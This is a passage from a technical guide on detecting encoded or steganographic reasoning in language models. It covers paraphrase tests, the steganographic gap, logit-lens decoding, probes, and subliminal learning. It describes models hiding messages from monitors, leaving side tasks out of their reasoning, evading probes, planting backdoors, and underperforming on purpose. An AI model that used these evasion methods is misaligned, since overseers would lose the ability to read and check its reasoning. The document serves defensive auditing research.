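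- **Several unrelated models.** Sullivan and Koller had no sample of ideal human reasoning either, so they averaged over three chat models, on the assumption that all three were unlikely to have drifted in the same way. They describe the result as a noisy approximation. It may reveal that a model's language is unusual, but not whether the cause is a code.

An auditor who suspects a particular secret can test for it without ordinary text. In the shop example, the auditor gives the model many pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the night guard will be away, and asks when the shop closes. The guard's plans shouldn't affect the answer. The auditor then trains a classifier to tell from the answer which prompt the model received. If the classifier does better than chance on new pairs, the answers carry information about the guard.

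The test works even if every answer looks natural and the auditor doesn't know the code. But it can find only a secret that the auditor thought to vary. It also fails if the sender encrypts the secret with fresh key bits for each text, because the wording then has no visible connection with the guard.

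## Testing whether a model's reasoning depends on its exact wording

An auditor who has no sample of innocent reasoning can paraphrase a model's chain of thought and see whether the model's answers get worse. If the model solves a problem when continuing from its own words but fails when continuing from a faithful paraphrase, the original wording may have helped it. This test works even if the text looks ordinary and the auditor doesn't know how any hidden information is encoded.

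The test can reveal only a code that the model itself needs to reach its answer. If a model hides a message for someone else in its chain of thought, a paraphrase can erase the message without making the answer worse, in which case the test doesn't detect it.

### Rewording the reasoning of a finished model

The simplest version has four steps.

1. Choose problems that the model usually solves with written reasoning and usually fails without it. On other problems the reasoning may not be load-bearing, meaning that the model doesn't need it to reach the answer, and then rewording it can't reveal anything.
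2. Let the model reason, and cut each chain of thought off before it states the answer. Otherwise the model could simply copy the answer from the paraphrase.
3. Have a different model paraphrase the partial reasoning.
4. Let the original model continue from the paraphrase as if it had written it. Compare its accuracy with its accuracy when it continues from its own words.

Accuracy can drop for innocent reasons, such as the paraphraser losing a number or a step. To check, the auditor can give both the original and the paraphrase to an unrelated model that is unlikely to share a code with the first. If that model also does worse with the paraphrase, the paraphraser probably removed something that any reader would need.

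The model may also do worse because the text looks unfamiliar. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) reports this effect in exploratory tests on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into separate blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics problems by 7%. A fair comparison therefore needs a control that applies the same interruptions and formatting to the model's own words.

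Suppose a model scores 90% normally, 83% when its own words arrive in blocks, and 80% when another model also paraphrases the blocks. Rewording then accounts for only 3 of the 10 lost points. If an unrelated model loses 2 points from the same paraphrases, a hidden code could explain only about 1 point, and distinguishing that from chance would take many thousands of trials.

Unfamiliar vocabulary is harder to control for. One commenter on Roger's post suggested first training the model to work with a paraphraser that keeps interrupting it. This would make the paraphrases familiar, but the model could also learn a version of its code that still works after paraphrasing.

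In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tried paraphrasing a model's reasoning, cutting it short and replacing it with filler. These changes sometimes altered the model's answers. The researchers concluded that the benefit of written reasoning did not seem to come from its particular phrasing. But their experiments predate the use of long reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

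### Training a student on paraphrased reasoning

In the main experiment, Roger trained new models instead of interrupting a finished one. The training was a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate text written by another model.

Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 chains of thought in which the early Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved mathematics problems correctly. Roger then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. Each copy solved new problems without any paraphrasing of its reasoning. If the originals contained a useful code, only the first copy could learn it, so that copy should do better.

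The two students scored almost the same on 1,500 attempts at the competition problems. Roger's later calculations imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, whereas scores were more than 50 points lower without written reasoning. Four weaker base models scored much lower, but learning from paraphrases instead of originals again made little difference.

The experiment included several controls:

- **Reasoning that isn't load-bearing.** Students that learned to answer with an empty chain of thought did poorly, and so did students that learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The problems therefore required real written reasoning, and extra tokens alone were not enough.
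- **Lost content.** Roger discarded any pair in which the paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, which removed about a tenth of them. In a variant without this filter, where the paraphraser worked on one chunk at a time, the students did slightly worse.
- **Unfamiliar style.** Roger told the paraphraser to use common formatting, because a base model may find rare styles harder to learn.

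The paraphrases were not perfect. In one published example, the model correctly calculates that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then decides to double-check. In the paraphrase, the model calls this calculation wrong before checking it. Errors like this would tend to lower the second student's score, so the small gap is more reassuring than it would be with flawless paraphrases.

Another test shows how damaging the text can by itself lower a score. Roger deleted random words from the reasoning before training a student model on it. Deleting 5% of the words reduced the student's accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it much more. The loss was about the same for original and paraphrased reasoning, so a fragile hidden code isn't needed to explain it, and text with missing words may just be harder to imitate.

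A paraphraser rarely removes every trace of a code, so the gap between the students may understate how much the code helps. In reply to a commenter, Roger estimated the largest contribution consistent with the result. If the gap is g and the paraphraser destroys a fraction b of the code's usefulness, the code contributes about g/b. Roger would be very surprised if b were less than 20%, which gives

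1.4 / 0.2 = 7 points.

This is small compared with the 50 points that written reasoning adds. Roger would be very concerned about a gap of 5 points, because a code could then account for 25 points, about half the benefit.

Roger called this a rough sketch, partly because a little visible reasoning might provide most of the benefit. It also ignores chance, which can easily shift the gap by about 3 points with 1,500 attempts per student. The true gap could therefore be more than 4 points, and the code's contribution more than 20. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that most of this model's mathematical reasoning was hidden in its wording.

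### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic repeated Roger's test on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and published the results in February 2026 in the model's *System Card*, a public report on its abilities and safety. Anwar and colleagues wrote in April that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have publicly reported an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

Anthropic used 11,000 mathematics transcripts from Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning and a paraphraser based on Claude Sonnet 4. A new prompt made this paraphraser copy long passages less often than Roger's had. The two students then attempted each problem in AIME 2025, a hard school mathematics competition, 16 times and performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses from its reasoning on mathematics.

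The competition has only 30 problems, and each student made 480 attempts in total. With a sample this small, chance can produce a difference of up to about 6 points. If the paraphraser destroyed only a fifth of a code's usefulness, a code that added 30 points to a student's score would produce a gap of only 6. The new paraphraser probably destroys more than a fifth, but Anthropic's test is still less precise than Roger's.

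Mathematics may also be the wrong place to look for a code. Training favours a code when it penalises plain reasoning. Anthropic tried to keep such pressure out of Opus 4.6's training, but a technical error let the reward depend on the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. In all of these, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. If the model learned a code there, a mathematics test might well not show it.

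*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, an outside review, also takes the result only as a sign that nothing lost in paraphrasing was important in training. The model may still leave relevant information out of its reasoning. In another test, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. A paraphrase test can't detect such omissions, because leaving something out doesn't require a code hidden in the wording.

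Anthropic ran the paraphrase test on a version of Opus 4.6 from before the end of training. This is a minor weakness, because most of the reinforcement learning was already complete and Anthropic expects that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually. Applying the result to later models is riskier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, has its own section on ruling out encoded content. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This is a good reason to repeat the test on each new model, although it is not evidence of encoded reasoning.

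### What a gap or its absence can mean

Anwar and colleagues argue that the student test is a poor way to look for encoded reasoning because every result has both an innocent explanation and a worrying one.

If the students do equally well, the original reasoning may have had no useful code, or the code may have survived paraphrasing and both students may have learned it. In Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment, the mild paraphraser, whose prompt was adapted from Roger's, removed only one of six simple codes. Anthropic used Claude models to paraphrase text from other Claude models, so the paraphraser may even recognise a code and preserve it. Roger agreed that this is not ideal but thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very unlikely to have picked up a code from its successor. Claude 3.5 Haiku was not a practical alternative because Roger found that getting it to paraphrase long texts was very hard.

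A paraphraser can also change a code without destroying it. Suppose the model writes a numbered list whenever an equation will follow and a bulleted list otherwise. If the paraphraser always swaps the two types, the second student can learn the reversed code. It can't if the paraphraser makes every list bulleted or picks each list's type at random. Roger's paraphraser used both methods, standardising the text with rules and using random sampling for the rest.

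The loan experiment seems to contain a case of reversal. After aggressive paraphrasing, the model that relied on "employment" or "job" made the right decision only 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reversing each of its decisions would therefore give the right answer 62% of the time. Some of the information had survived, apparently because the paraphraser tended to swap the two words.

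A third possible explanation for equal scores is that the first student never learned the code. A few thousand examples may be too few, especially if the base model must learn both to write the code and to use it. An auditor can check for this by planting a known code in some reasoning and running the whole procedure on it. If no gap appears, the procedure can't detect a code of that kind, and equal scores on the real reasoning mean little. Neither Roger nor Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card reports such a check.

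If the student trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a useful code, damaged the content or produced a style that is harder to learn. Linguistic drift could also be the cause, because a paraphraser may misread words that the model uses with unusual meanings.

Rewriting more aggressively doesn't solve these problems. In the loan experiment, it damaged more of the content and still left the codes carried by meaning almost intact. Anwar and colleagues prefer to compare how much a suspected receiver and an uninformed reader each gain from the original text.

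They are right that equal scores can't rule out encoded reasoning, but the test is still useful. Equal scores show that the students didn't need whatever wording the paraphraser removed, and an auditor can measure how much was removed. The critics also tested only the paraphrasing step and didn't train students on the results, so they haven't shown that a student would learn the codes that survived. They acknowledge that loan summaries may offer more ways to hide information in meaning than mathematics does.

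### Telling a code from other faults

Rewording a chain of thought is more informative when other changes to it are tested too. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) proposes three measurements. Each uses p, the probability that the model gives its answer after its original reasoning, and q, the probability that it gives the same answer after the reasoning is edited.

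- For **Necessity**, the researchers remove the reasoning.
- For **Paraphrasability**, another model rewords it.
- For **Substantivity**, they replace it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated task.

The score for Necessity and Substantivity is

(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q),

and for Paraphrasability it is the same expression with the sign reversed. A score of zero means that the edit made no difference. If paraphrasing lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.1, Paraphrasability is −0.91.

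The combination of scores should indicate what is wrong.

| How the model reasons | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain language that it needs | positive | near 0 | positive |
| In a code | positive | negative | positive |
| Internally, while writing irrelevant text | positive | near 0 | near 0 |
| It has the answer first and justifies it afterwards | near 0 | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |

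To test this, Liu and colleagues trained copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to show each fault. They used three kinds of puzzle, including finding the largest connected area in a grid. A small model solved these puzzles less than 20% of the time without written reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. To create the code, they replaced numbers and important words according to a fixed list. As training progressed, each measurement moved in the expected direction for the fault it was meant to detect. Paraphrasability scores were similar with a second paraphraser.

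The signal for the code was strongest early in training and later weakened, most clearly on the grid puzzles. A developer who measures only the finished model could therefore miss it. The code was also a relatively easy test case, because the prompt explicitly described it and the encoded text was obviously strange. The experiment shows that the three measurements can separate known faults, but not that they would detect a code in natural-looking prose.

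The formula also exaggerates small changes when the model is nearly certain. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 gives a Paraphrasability score of −0.67, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 gives only −0.33. The researchers compare each score with that of a healthy version of the same model. This helps, but an auditor should also look at the probabilities. If the supposedly healthy version already has a code, the auditor may miss it when comparing scores.

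### Whether models notice the edits

When an auditor gives a trained model an altered version of its reasoning, the model may detect the change, infer that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models could detect such changes: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They altered half of the chains of thought and asked the models which ones had changed.

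The models did no better than chance at noticing changes to their reasoning when they weren't warned that it might have been changed. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and often not by a statistically significant amount. This was true even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Paraphrases were no easier to notice. In another test, the researchers told the models that one step had been reworded, and the models identified it only a few percent of the time. They were much better at finding an inserted step unrelated to the problem, with accuracies from 42.5% to 89.5%.

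The models detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own. They seem to detect odd passages in general rather than departures from their own style.

An auditor's careful paraphrase is therefore unlikely to make these models suspicious, but a clumsy one that adds irrelevant material might. Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading commercial models because outsiders can't insert reasoning into them. A developer can do this with its own model, and should ask it the same questions before relying on a paraphrase test.

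A model can also do worse on altered text without detecting the alteration. In Roger's experiment, an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy just from dividing its thoughts into blocks. The formatting control is therefore needed even when the model doesn't detect the change. The student test avoids both problems because each student writes all of its own reasoning.

### Reading the results together

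The first five rows of the table apply to a finished model and the last three to a pair of students.

| What the auditor finds | What it supports | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The model does as well with no written reasoning | Its reasoning isn't load-bearing on these problems | Choose harder problems |
| It does worse with its own words in the test's format | The format disturbs the model | Subtract this loss, or change the format |
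| It does worse with paraphrases, and an unrelated model does equally worse | The paraphraser lost content | Use a more faithful paraphraser |
| It does worse with paraphrases, and an unrelated model doesn't | The model depends on its wording, through a code, drift or a familiar style | Try other paraphrasers and look for the words that matter |
| It does equally well with paraphrases | It doesn't need the wording that the paraphraser removed | Measure how much wording changed, and test codes that might survive |
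| The students score equally, and the same procedure detects a planted code | The original reasoning probably has no useful code of that kind on these tasks | Test other codes and tasks where training penalised plain reasoning |
| The students score equally, with no planted code as a check | Weak evidence against a code, because it may have survived or the student may not have learned it | Plant a code and repeat the test |
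| The student trained on paraphrases does worse | A code, drift, lost content or a style that is hard to learn | Check the paraphrases for errors, then repeat with another paraphraser |

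## Detecting hidden content by its effects and from the model's activations

Someone who hides a message usually wants the receiver to do something with it. If Alice's letter secretly tells Bob when the night guard will be away, Bob will pick a better night to escape than a prisoner who reads the same letter without knowing the code. An auditor who finds nothing odd in a text can look for this difference in how well readers act on it.

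Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They give the same text to the suspected receiver and to a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If the text helps the receiver more with some task, it probably contains information that the trusted reader can't use. In principle, the auditor needs no sample of innocent reasoning, because the method compares two readers of the same text.

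### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Classical information theory does not account for how hard it is to extract information from a text. An encrypted letter can contain as much information as the original, but a reader without the key cannot use it. Usable information, a concept that Anwar and colleagues adapt from a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues, includes only what a particular kind of reader can use to give better answers.

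Let X be a task, Y its right answer and Z the suspect text. V is the set of strategies open to a kind of reader, and u is the score for an answer, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best average score that the reader can reach without the text is

U(Y|X) = max E[u(Y, d(X))],

where the maximum runs over all strategies d in V. With the text, the strategy can use Z as well, and the best average score is U(Y|X,Z). The usable information is the improvement:

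I(Z→Y|X) = U(Y|X,Z) − U(Y|X).

Processing a text can increase its usable information. Translating a French letter into English adds no facts, but it makes the facts usable to a reader who knows only English.

The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the trusted reader's. The normalised gap divides this difference by the receiver's usable information. Suppose the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the trusted reader's from 50% to 60%. The receiver gains 40 points and the reader gains 10, so

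gap = 40 − 10 = 30 points,

normalised gap = 30 / 40 = 0.75.

The trusted reader could not get three-quarters of what the receiver gained from the text. The normalised gap can mislead when the receiver gains very little. If the text adds 2 points for the receiver and nothing for the reader, the normalised gap is 1, even though a 2-point difference may be due to chance. An auditor should therefore report both the raw and the normalised gap.

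### How the gap behaves in experiments

Anwar and colleagues first checked that the gap rises with the amount of concealment. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote chains of thought for school mathematics problems, and the researchers spelled out the numbers in words. The receiver, the same model, saw the original text. The trusted reader saw a version in which a program had encoded a random share of the words with the ROT-13 cipher. Both had to answer without writing any reasoning of their own. The table gives the normalised gap for two trusted readers.

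| Share of words enciphered | Reader: the same 14-billion-parameter model | Reader: a 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.02 | −0.32 |
| 25% | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No model hid anything in this test, so it shows only that the measure responds to concealment. For a more realistic case, the researchers trained models on the coin-flip task with reinforcement learning that rewarded code words in the reasoning. One model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another learned those two words plus "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

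When the four-word model was the receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 against a reader that knew none of the words, 0.29 against the two-word model and about zero against an identical copy. When the two-word model was the receiver, the gap was 0.70 against the reader that knew none. The reader knew two fewer code words than the receiver in both the 0.29 and 0.70 cases, so an auditor can't predict the gap by counting the words a reader doesn't know. A reader that knows "Sun" and "Moon" can probably guess the other two from context.

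When the researchers had ordinary Qwen models reason for longer about the two-word model's text, the gap shrank and the models worked out the code more often. A large gap measured against a reader that had to answer instantly may therefore only mean that the code takes some effort to break.

The gap also depends on the task. In another test, the researchers enciphered words with ROT-13, which leaves digits unchanged. With 80% of the words enciphered, the gap was about 0.1 points when the task was to solve the mathematics problem, and 44 points when it was to tell whether the text contained a remark showing that the model knew it was being tested. An auditor who scored only the mathematics would have judged the text harmless.

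A signal that anyone can read should produce no gap, and the researchers tested this with loan applications. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write favourable summaries for Welsh applicants and unfavourable ones for English applicants, without mentioning nationality. The trained model and the untrained base model both made the right decision from these summaries about 88% of the time, but the base model gained more from the text because it had started from a lower accuracy. When the task was to name the applicant's nationality, neither model gained anything, so the gap was zero.

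This means that a monitor of similar ability has access to the same signal, but the summaries still aren't harmless, since the model was deciding loans by nationality. Even that access depends on the reader. In the researchers' paraphrasing experiment, one planted code also consisted of favourable or unfavourable readings of the same facts, and they measured a gap of 28 points for it. The trusted reader in that experiment had learned to judge ordinary summaries, presumably by relying on the finances rather than the tone.

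### A paraphraser that translates the code

The gap can also be used as a training target. Anwar and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter paraphraser to rewrite the four-word model's reasoning, rewarding it for a small gap and penalising it when the receiver's answer changed. The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. The receiver still gained 51 points from the text, while the ignorant reader's gain rose from 3.5 points to 48. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answer and the accuracy left the gap at 0.91.

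This paraphraser makes the code's content readable, whereas most paraphrasing defences try to destroy the code. The model can therefore still use its notes, and a monitor can check them. But training the paraphraser requires a receiver that can decode the hidden content and a task with known answers, so the method suits a code that the auditor has already detected. The paraphraser might also earn the reward by solving the coin problem itself and stating the answer, so an operator should check that the rewritten steps correspond to the original ones.

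### Finding a well-matched reader

If the trusted reader differs from the receiver in anything besides knowledge of the code, the gap will partly measure that difference.

Comparing the receiver with a weak reader can miss a code. In the ROT-13 test, unenciphered reasoning raised the small model's accuracy from 15% to 93%, a gain of 78 points. The receiver gained only 59 points because it could already solve more problems without help. The gap (the receiver's gain minus the small model's) was therefore negative before any words were enciphered, and it was still slightly negative when a quarter of the words were unreadable.

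The gap can also be too large because a reader is worse at decoding. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 158 texts with hidden messages, along with the rule for encoding the messages. The rule did not specify how the encoded bits would appear in the text. Gemini-3.5-Flash, which had written 153 of the texts, recovered 157 messages. GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

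This difference came partly from not knowing the pattern and partly from a lack of skill. For a separate set of 72 texts, the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. This raised the number of messages recovered from 5 to 57 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 16 to 30 for GPT-5.4-mini. An auditor can run the same check by teaching the trusted reader a known code. If the reader still does much worse with that code than the receiver does, a gap between them on the suspect text may come from the reader's weaker skill rather than from a secret code.

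Another problem is that a reader model related to the sender may also be able to read its code. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a substitution cipher while it planted a backdoor in a program. The reasoning mentioned the secret input that would activate the backdoor. After 5,000 training examples, the fine-tuned model could recover the secret from 87% of the texts. Ordinary GPT-4.1 recovered it from 80% and GPT-5 from only 30%, so the gap between sender and reader was much larger with GPT-5. The researchers suggest that related models may share habits that help them read the cipher, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have interfered. They recommend trying several readers, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

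An unfamiliar style can also confuse a reader. The receiver was 27 to 52 points more accurate than the trusted reader on the six planted loan codes from the paraphrasing section, including the two that no paraphraser removed. The gap was largest for the code based on capital letters in headings, but the summaries containing that code were also longer and more hesitant than the ones the reader had learned from. When the researchers asked the reader to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and the gap fell to about 35 points.

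This reader had learned the task from 1,500 ordinary summaries that the researchers knew contained no code. An auditor of a real model doesn't have such a sample, and the method was supposed to make one unnecessary. A reader that follows written instructions doesn't need one, but it may do the task less well.

An auditor can also edit the hidden message to check whether the receiver follows it. Tailor and colleagues changed a single character of the hidden message in 58 texts, and Gemini returned the original message for 44 of them and the new one for only four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one for 48 of 49 texts. It probably corrected the single-character changes as if they were spelling mistakes. An auditor should therefore replace the whole message with a different plausible one.

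### Whether the method catches perfectly secure schemes

No statistical test of the text can detect a perfectly secure scheme, but the receiver still learns the message and acts on it. Anwar and colleagues argue that the gap can therefore reveal such a scheme.

They connect the two approaches with a simple task, which is to say whether a text hides a message when the odds are even. A receiver that always knows is right every time and gains 50 points over guessing. Even a trusted reader with unlimited computing power can gain at most half the total variation distance, TV, between the two kinds of text. The normalised gap is then

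1 − (TV/2) / (1/2) = 1 − TV.

Under perfect security TV is 0, so the gap reaches its maximum of 1 when statistical tests are useless. This claim is right in principle but holds only in some circumstances. The calculation assumes a receiver that recognises every hidden message and answers truthfully. The experiments used ciphers, code words and simple choices of wording or emphasis, and none tested a perfectly secure scheme.

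The auditor must be able to give the text to the receiver again in a setting where the receiver's actions can do no harm. A developer who suspects a model of leaving notes for itself can do this easily by rerunning the model in a sandbox, but it is impossible when the receiver is a person outside the company. If the receiver is a program with a secret key, the auditor needs a working copy that includes the key.

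The auditor must also choose a task that the message helps with, and know the right answers. If Alice's letter is about the night guard and the auditor asks Bob when the shop closes, the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a message can exist that leaves no gap on any of them. Such a message is of no use for the listed tasks, so an auditor who lists the harms that matter will miss mainly messages about other things, such as a watermark that identifies the provider. The size of the gap hardly depends on the amount of hidden information, because even a single bit can produce a large gap if the right answer depends on it.

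The test can detect hidden content only if its effects appear during the test, under the same conditions as in real use. A receiver that saves an instruction for next month shows no gap today. The test can also fail if the receiver lacks context it needs to decode the message. Suppose Alice and Bob can both see a lamp in the prison yard, which is lit on a random half of days. Alice writes "shut" if either the guard will be away or the lamp is lit, but not both. Bob looks at the lamp to work out whether the guard will be away. If the auditor tests Bob in a room without a window, he can't see the lamp. "Shut" is equally likely whether or not the guard will be away, so Bob can't infer the guard's plans from the word alone and does no better than the trusted reader. An AI agent with web access could similarly rely on anything on the internet that the test environment lacks, or on a sign that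 it is being tested.

A receiver may also do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder in their test than in most, because a receiver that ignored the text completely would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, it would have to match the trusted reader's score, and the auditor can make that harder by keeping the reader's identity secret or using several readers. They haven't tested this defence.

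### Reading enciphered reasoning from the activations

An auditor with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes. A model that writes in a code may still represent the plain meaning internally.

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks tested a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that they had fine-tuned to reason in ROT-13. They asked it 50 questions, such as what the capital is of the state where the US president in 1905 was born, which requires identifying the president and then the state. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly.

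They read the activations with the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into token scores. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows the token the model would write if it stopped there. In the middle and later layers, the highest-scoring token was often the English word that the model was about to write in cipher. The match was best around layer 58.

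The pipeline then works as follows.

1. For each token of the enciphered reasoning, the logit lens picks the most likely word at layer 58. The researchers keep it only if its score is high enough, and they drop repeats.
2. A small language model rewrites the resulting string of words as readable English.
3. A larger model compares this reconstruction with the true reasoning and scores the similarity from 0 to 10.

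For the question about 1905, the first step produced fragments such as "capital city state where US president 190 was born", followed by Roosevelt, New York and Albany. Keeping only high-scoring words improved the reconstructions considerably, but averaging several layers hardly helped. Reconstructions from layer 40 were much worse.

The pipeline doesn't use the cipher, but Fang and Marks used the true English text to find the best layer. An auditor without that text could try every layer and see which one gives readable sentences. Fang and Marks also searched for one idea at a time. They recorded the activations for a name such as "Sally Ride" and found similar activations where the enciphered reasoning mentioned her. This works best around layer 20, but the auditor has to know which idea to look for.

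ROT-13 is an easy case. Each coded word corresponds to one English word, and the model learned the cipher from translations of its own English reasoning, through a light form of fine-tuning that may have left its middle layers still representing that reasoning in English. Fang and Marks warn that a code that arises in reinforcement learning may be more complex and may not map onto English as directly. The result is good evidence that a simple cipher doesn't hide ordinary reasoning from someone who has the model's weights, but much weaker evidence about reasoning that never had an English version.

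### Probes for leaked secrets

A probe is a simple model trained to predict some fact from activations. If it predicts accurately, the activations contain the fact in an easily accessible form, as *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains.

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, fine-tuned Llama and Ministral models to leak a secret and then used probes on them. The secret was four random letters in the prompt, and the models hid them as 32 bits in the wording of a harmless answer. Statistical tests on the text are unreliable here because harmless fine-tuning also changes how a model writes.

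Two kinds of probe were tested on 1,000 answers, each with a different secret. One kind predicted the secret's individual bits. At the final layer, it was usually 95 to 100% accurate for the fine-tuned models and about 60% accurate for the original models, but it failed for one of the encoding methods. An auditor needs to know the code to use this probe, and could then simply decode the text instead.

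The other kind of probe is more useful in practice. It predicts a numerical representation of the secret itself, so the auditor needs to know the secrets in the test prompts but not the code. The difference between fine-tuned and original models was smaller with this probe. It still appeared in all the main tests, though less clearly for a fully fine-tuned Ministral model. The probe also worked in most cases when the researchers scrambled the bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. This could help detect encrypted secrets, which the paired-prompt test described earlier can miss. A model has to process a secret before encrypting it, and this processing may be detectable in the activations.

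Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, extended the test to five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network, setting each threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. Each probe detected four of the five models, and together they detected all five. An auditor who flags a model when either probe does should expect a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers set the thresholds using unmodified models and didn't measure how often harmless fine-tuning would trigger a false alarm.

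Models that the researchers trained to avoid these probes evaded both of them and still leaked their secrets. Detection worked again for all five models when the test prompts all used the same sentence with only the topic changed. The researchers' explanation is that such a model mixes the secret with the many harmless variations in how a prompt can be worded, so a probe can't pick it out until those variations are removed. Auditors should therefore include very uniform prompts in any probe test. It isn't known whether probes would still catch a model trained to evade them on uniform prompts too.

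All these probes need the original model for comparison and a guess about where the secret is. They suit a company that has downloaded a fine-tuned model and wants to know whether it leaks passwords. They are less suited to a developer who suspects that a model invented a code during training, because the developer doesn't know what the model might be hiding.

They also test only messaging, while the ROT-13 work tests encoded reasoning. Schulz and colleagues knew of no demonstration of steganographic reasoning before their own in September 2026, so there was no known example to test these earlier detectors on.

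### Detectors of unwritten reasoning

Activations can also reveal reasoning that a model never puts into its text in any form. Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B read meaningless filler before answering questions about short programs, and trained probes to predict the right answer from the model's activations over the filler. From layer 15 of 94 onwards, the probes did better when the filler was a list of animals, which raised the model's accuracy a lot, than when it was a list of Fibonacci numbers, which raised it only a little.

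The researchers caution that the model may not use everything a probe can find. Copying the activations in layers 0 to 30 from a run with the animal list into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. This suggests that the early activations matter, though they may only steer later computation. In another task, filler helped even when the model couldn't connect it to the question, so the benefit there can't have come from using the filler to work on the problem.

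A probe for the final answer can't show whether the model worked through any steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* studies models that reason in activations instead of words, and trains separate probes for the current value, the next value and the final answer of a step-by-step calculation. An auditor can train these probes only for tasks whose intermediate values are known.

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, tried to detect unwritten reasoning mainly from models' behaviour. They gave two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models 50 school mathematics problems in three ways: asking for step-by-step reasoning, asking for a direct answer, and giving no instruction about reasoning. Their score combines six measurements, such as how uncertain the model is about each next token and whether rewording the question changes the answer.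 The score is positive if a model given no instruction behaves more as it does when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a direct answer.

Both models scored well above zero, at 1.87 and 1.41. But the original version of the score was also high for one-step sums and factual questions, which need no reasoning, because it partly measured the length of the answers. After the researchers corrected for length, seven of eight such control tests showed no significant effect. The one measurement that used activations contributed little. Suppressing the apparently important steps lowered accuracy more than suppressing other steps in 33 cases, and less in 37.

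A bigger problem is that the models often wrote a lot when given no instruction. On a second set of questions, the median length was 254 tokens for one model and 1,012 for the other, compared with 6 for direct answers. The score may therefore reflect ordinary written reasoning. Singh and colleagues say the score doesn't prove hidden reasoning, and an auditor shouldn't use it as a detector yet.

Evidence from hidden content's effects and evidence from the model's activations cannot replace each other. If a probe finds a running total in the activations while the model writes about train times, the model may be hiding the total in its wording or only calculating it internally. To tell which, the auditor can give a fresh copy of the model the text without the original numbers or any stored activations. If a probe can still recover the total from the copy's activations, the wording carries it.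 If not, the total was probably never in the text, and normalising or paraphrasing the text would not remove it from the original model's activations.

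## Checking text that will be used to train other models

Developers now train many models partly on text that other models wrote. A student model trained on such text can acquire a trait of the teacher model that wrote it, even if the text has no visible connection to the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their main experiment had four steps.

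1. A teacher model receives an instruction that gives it a trait, such as "You love owls."
2. The teacher does an unrelated task, such as adding up to ten numbers to a short sequence.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers. The researchers then ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

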